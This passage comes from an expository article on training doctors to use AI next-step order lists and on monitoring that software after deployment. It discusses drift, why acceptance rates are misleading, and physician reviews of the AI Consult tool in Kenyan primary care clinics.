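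Medical educators have begun to propose exercises of this kind. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggest giving students a case with an AI-generated list of diagnoses, some plausible but inconsistent with how the body works, and asking them to find the faults. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot in which second-year medical students heard a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then worked with a chatbot built into a diagnostic exercise.

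In *Which curriculum components do medical students find most helpful*, Waldock, Lam and colleagues (2025) gave final-year students ten answers from GPT-3.5, five of them wrong, and asked which earlier teaching had helped them judge the answers. The students' responses can guide course design, but students may be mistaken about what helped them, and the survey did not compare students with and without any particular teaching.

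Clinicians can also learn from software while they use it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied AI Consult, an assistant in Kenyan clinics that flags serious problems in a clinician's notes in red. Over time, clinicians with the assistant learned from its corrections and made fewer of the mistakes that trigger a red flag, even before seeing its feedback on a given note.

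The same process could do harm with a next-step list. A doctor who sees every day that most colleagues order free thyroxine may start to order it unprompted. She would have learned the hospital's habits, good and bad, but not when the list is wrong.

### A short lesson for a next-step list

Before doctors use a next-step list, they need to learn that it reports past practice, that its scores are not thresholds for action, and that the right step may be missing. A doctor could agree with all of this on a slide and still click on the first item, so cases would probably teach it better.

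For the first point, the doctors could order tests for a child with obesity from the endocrinology clinic's ranked list, then see which of those tests the clinic's specialists had approved. The case of the woman with a fever after bowel surgery would suit the second point. For the third, the doctors could read about the man with the new heart murmur and be asked what is missing from his list.

The lesson also needs cases where the list correctly includes a step the doctor forgot. Otherwise, she could pass by rejecting every suggestion.

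This lesson is only a proposal, but a hospital could test it fairly cheaply. It would teach the lesson to half of its new doctors and give the other half the same amount of time on ordinary cases. Both groups would then work through new cases in which some suggestions were right and others wrong, and the hospital would compare how often each group corrected its own errors and how often it kept its own right answers. The hospital should repeat the test some months later, because Ramezanzade and colleagues tested their students only once, after the training, and so did not measure how long any effect lasts.

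### Checks after the software goes live

A model that worked well elsewhere may fail at a new hospital or stop working well over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, propose checks for this. Before staff see any output, the hospital runs the model silently on its own patients. It repeats the evaluation at set intervals and whenever the model, the data or the software version changes. For each measure, it names someone responsible and decides in advance which results would lead it to restrict the software or switch it off. The scheme is sensible, but Sebin and Karaman Sebin say that nobody has yet validated it in practice.

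Drift is a change in a model's performance over time. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite a risk model used across the US Veterans Health Administration whose positive predictive value fell over the years while false positives rose. They also cite a finding that 44.9% of radiology AI devices cleared by US regulators had received software updates. A hospital that doesn't record which version produced each suggestion can't tell whether a change in performance came from a change in its patients or from a vendor's update.

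The usual check for drift in a next-step model compares its predictions with doctors' orders, but this can miss the most important kind of drift, in which doctors keep following outdated suggestions. Suppose a new guideline recommends against a certain blood test. If doctors stop ordering it, the model's accuracy falls and the hospital notices. But if they keep ordering it because it is still on the list, accuracy stays high and the hospital sees no problem. The hospital could catch this by hiding the list for a small random share of patients and watching whether their orders begin to differ from those of other patients. It should also manually review the list's common suggestions whenever a major guideline changes.

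### Why an acceptance rate is not enough

Software can easily log which suggestions doctors accept, so the acceptance rate will probably be the first number a hospital has. It is a very poor measure of whether doctors rely on the list appropriately. In an invented example, doctors on each of two wards see 100 suggestions, of which 80 are right for the patient and 20 are wrong.

| | Ward A | Ward B |
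|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted | 68 of 80 (85%) | 52 of 80 (65%) |
| Wrong suggestions accepted | 2 of 20 (10%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| All suggestions accepted | 70 of 100 (70%) | 70 of 100 (70%) |

Doctors on ward A and ward B both accept 70% of suggestions. Those on ward A reject nearly all of the bad suggestions, while those on ward B accept nearly all of the bad ones and reject a third of the good ones. If ward B's rate rose to 72%, its doctors could have accepted two more good suggestions, or the only two bad ones they had been rejecting.

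To split the rate this way, the hospital needs a source other than the order log to determine which suggestions were right. Accepting a suggestion creates the order, so if the hospital counts a suggestion as right when it matches the next order, every accepted suggestion will count as right.

To measure how often doctors accept right and wrong suggestions, the hospital needs clinicians who were not involved in the cases to judge a sample. Suppose the log holds 1,000 suggestions, of which doctors accepted 700 and rejected 300. Reviewers examine 100 of each and find that 90 of the accepted suggestions were right, as were 40 of the rejected ones. Scaled up to the whole log, that is 630 right and 70 wrong suggestions among those accepted, and 120 right and 180 wrong among those rejected. Doctors therefore accepted 630 of 750 right suggestions (84%) and 70 of 250 wrong ones (28%). The hospital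 has to scale up before calculating these rates because rejected suggestions make up half the sample but only 30% of the log. Without scaling, the rates would come out as 69% and 14%.

Even the split rate doesn't show what the doctor would have done without the list. She may have accepted a blood count she was about to order anyway, and OrderRex's 98% uptake has the same limitation. An experiment can record the doctor's decision before she sees a suggestion, as Chanda and colleagues did with physicians answering dermatology questions. Overall, those physicians corrected 64.3% of their initial errors when the assistant was right and kept 64.6% of their initially correct answers when it was wrong.

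Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Over-Relying on Reliance*, argue that measures such as trust, acceptance and reliance miss much of what determines whether clinical AI is useful. A doctor who rejects a suggested stent may still have benefited if the suggestion made her look at the angiogram again. This is a fair objection to using reliance as the only measure, but a hospital still needs to know how often its doctors accept wrong suggestions, because accepting them can hurt patients.

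### Reviewing real cases in Kenya

*Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reviewed an earlier version of AI Consult, which ran on GPT-4o in 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. The clinics were staffed mostly by clinical officers, who are not physicians but can diagnose and prescribe. Clinicians clicked a button to get advice on the notes they had entered, and did so in 47% of consultations between July and September 2024. A panel of trained physicians then compared the original notes, the advice and the final notes from 1,469 of those consultations.

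Clinicians changed something in response to the advice in 552 cases (38%). The reviewers found harmful recommendations in 115 cases, and in 67 of these (58%) the harmful advice appeared at least partly in the final notes. In 538 cases, the clinician's original notes contained a risk to the patient that either remained or was reduced with help from the advice. The advice helped in only 118 of these (22%). The share is about 25% if the count includes only cases where the advice explicitly addressed the remaining risk.

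All the clinicians had received an orientation to the tool, which covered its limitations and warned that it could make errors. As in the Pakistani trial, the results don't show how much worse they would have done without the orientation.

The gap between 58% and 22% doesn't prove that clinicians preferred bad advice. When the researchers re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers had rated as major safety concerns, most involved omissions, such as endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already written down. Clinicians follow such advice by leaving the plan unchanged, whereas following good advice usually means changing it. This would make the percentage for harmful advice higher even if clinicians treated all advice alike. The safeguard still failed in these cases, because the tool endorsed plans that needed correcting. In follow-up, the researchers found no patient injured by the harmful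 advice.

A hospital needs to review many cases to measure how often its clinicians follow harmful advice. Harmful advice was rare (8% of cases), so even with 1,469 reviews, the 95% confidence interval for the 58% estimate runs from about 49% to 67%. A hospital that reviewed 100 cases would find about eight with harmful advice, too few for a useful estimate.

#### When following advice is only partial

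*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports the same team's randomized trial of the next version, which commented automatically with green, yellow and red signals. Six family physicians reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts from 2025 and rated 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians had followed the advice fully in 195 cases and partly in 573, and ignored it in 232.

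The reviewers considered the clinician's decision to follow or not follow the advice justified in only 28% of cases, but a log that counted partial adherence as acceptance would show an acceptance rate of 77%, which looks excellent for advice of this quality. The totals imply that in at least 402 of the 1,000 cases, the clinician followed good advice at least in part and the reviewers still found the decision unjustified. Most likely, clinicians took some of the advice and left out parts that mattered. Similarly, if a doctor accepts the first two of five suggested next steps but leaves out the one the patient needed, the log could still count this as a success.

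Better advice also didn't clearly lead to better outcomes. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of patients whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of treatment failure were lower with the tool, but not significantly (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). Reviewers did rate the diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes more highly when clinicians had the tool.

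#### What reviewers can miss

Two reviewers should judge each case independently, and a third should settle their disagreements, because reviewers often differ. In the first Kenyan review, a single reviewer contributed 10 of the 37 major safety concerns. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* reports that agreement between two human raters ranged from 0.22 for treatment errors to 0.29 for errors in investigations, where 1 is perfect agreement.

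A review of red alerts also can't find the cases where the software should have raised an alert and didn't. Similarly, a review of accepted and rejected suggestions can't find the ultrasound that was missing from the list. To catch these omissions, the hospital should also sample whole cases. Reviewers would see the record as it stood when the list appeared, without the list or the doctor's decision, and write down which next steps they would accept, including waiting. Only then would they look at what the software suggested and what the doctor did.
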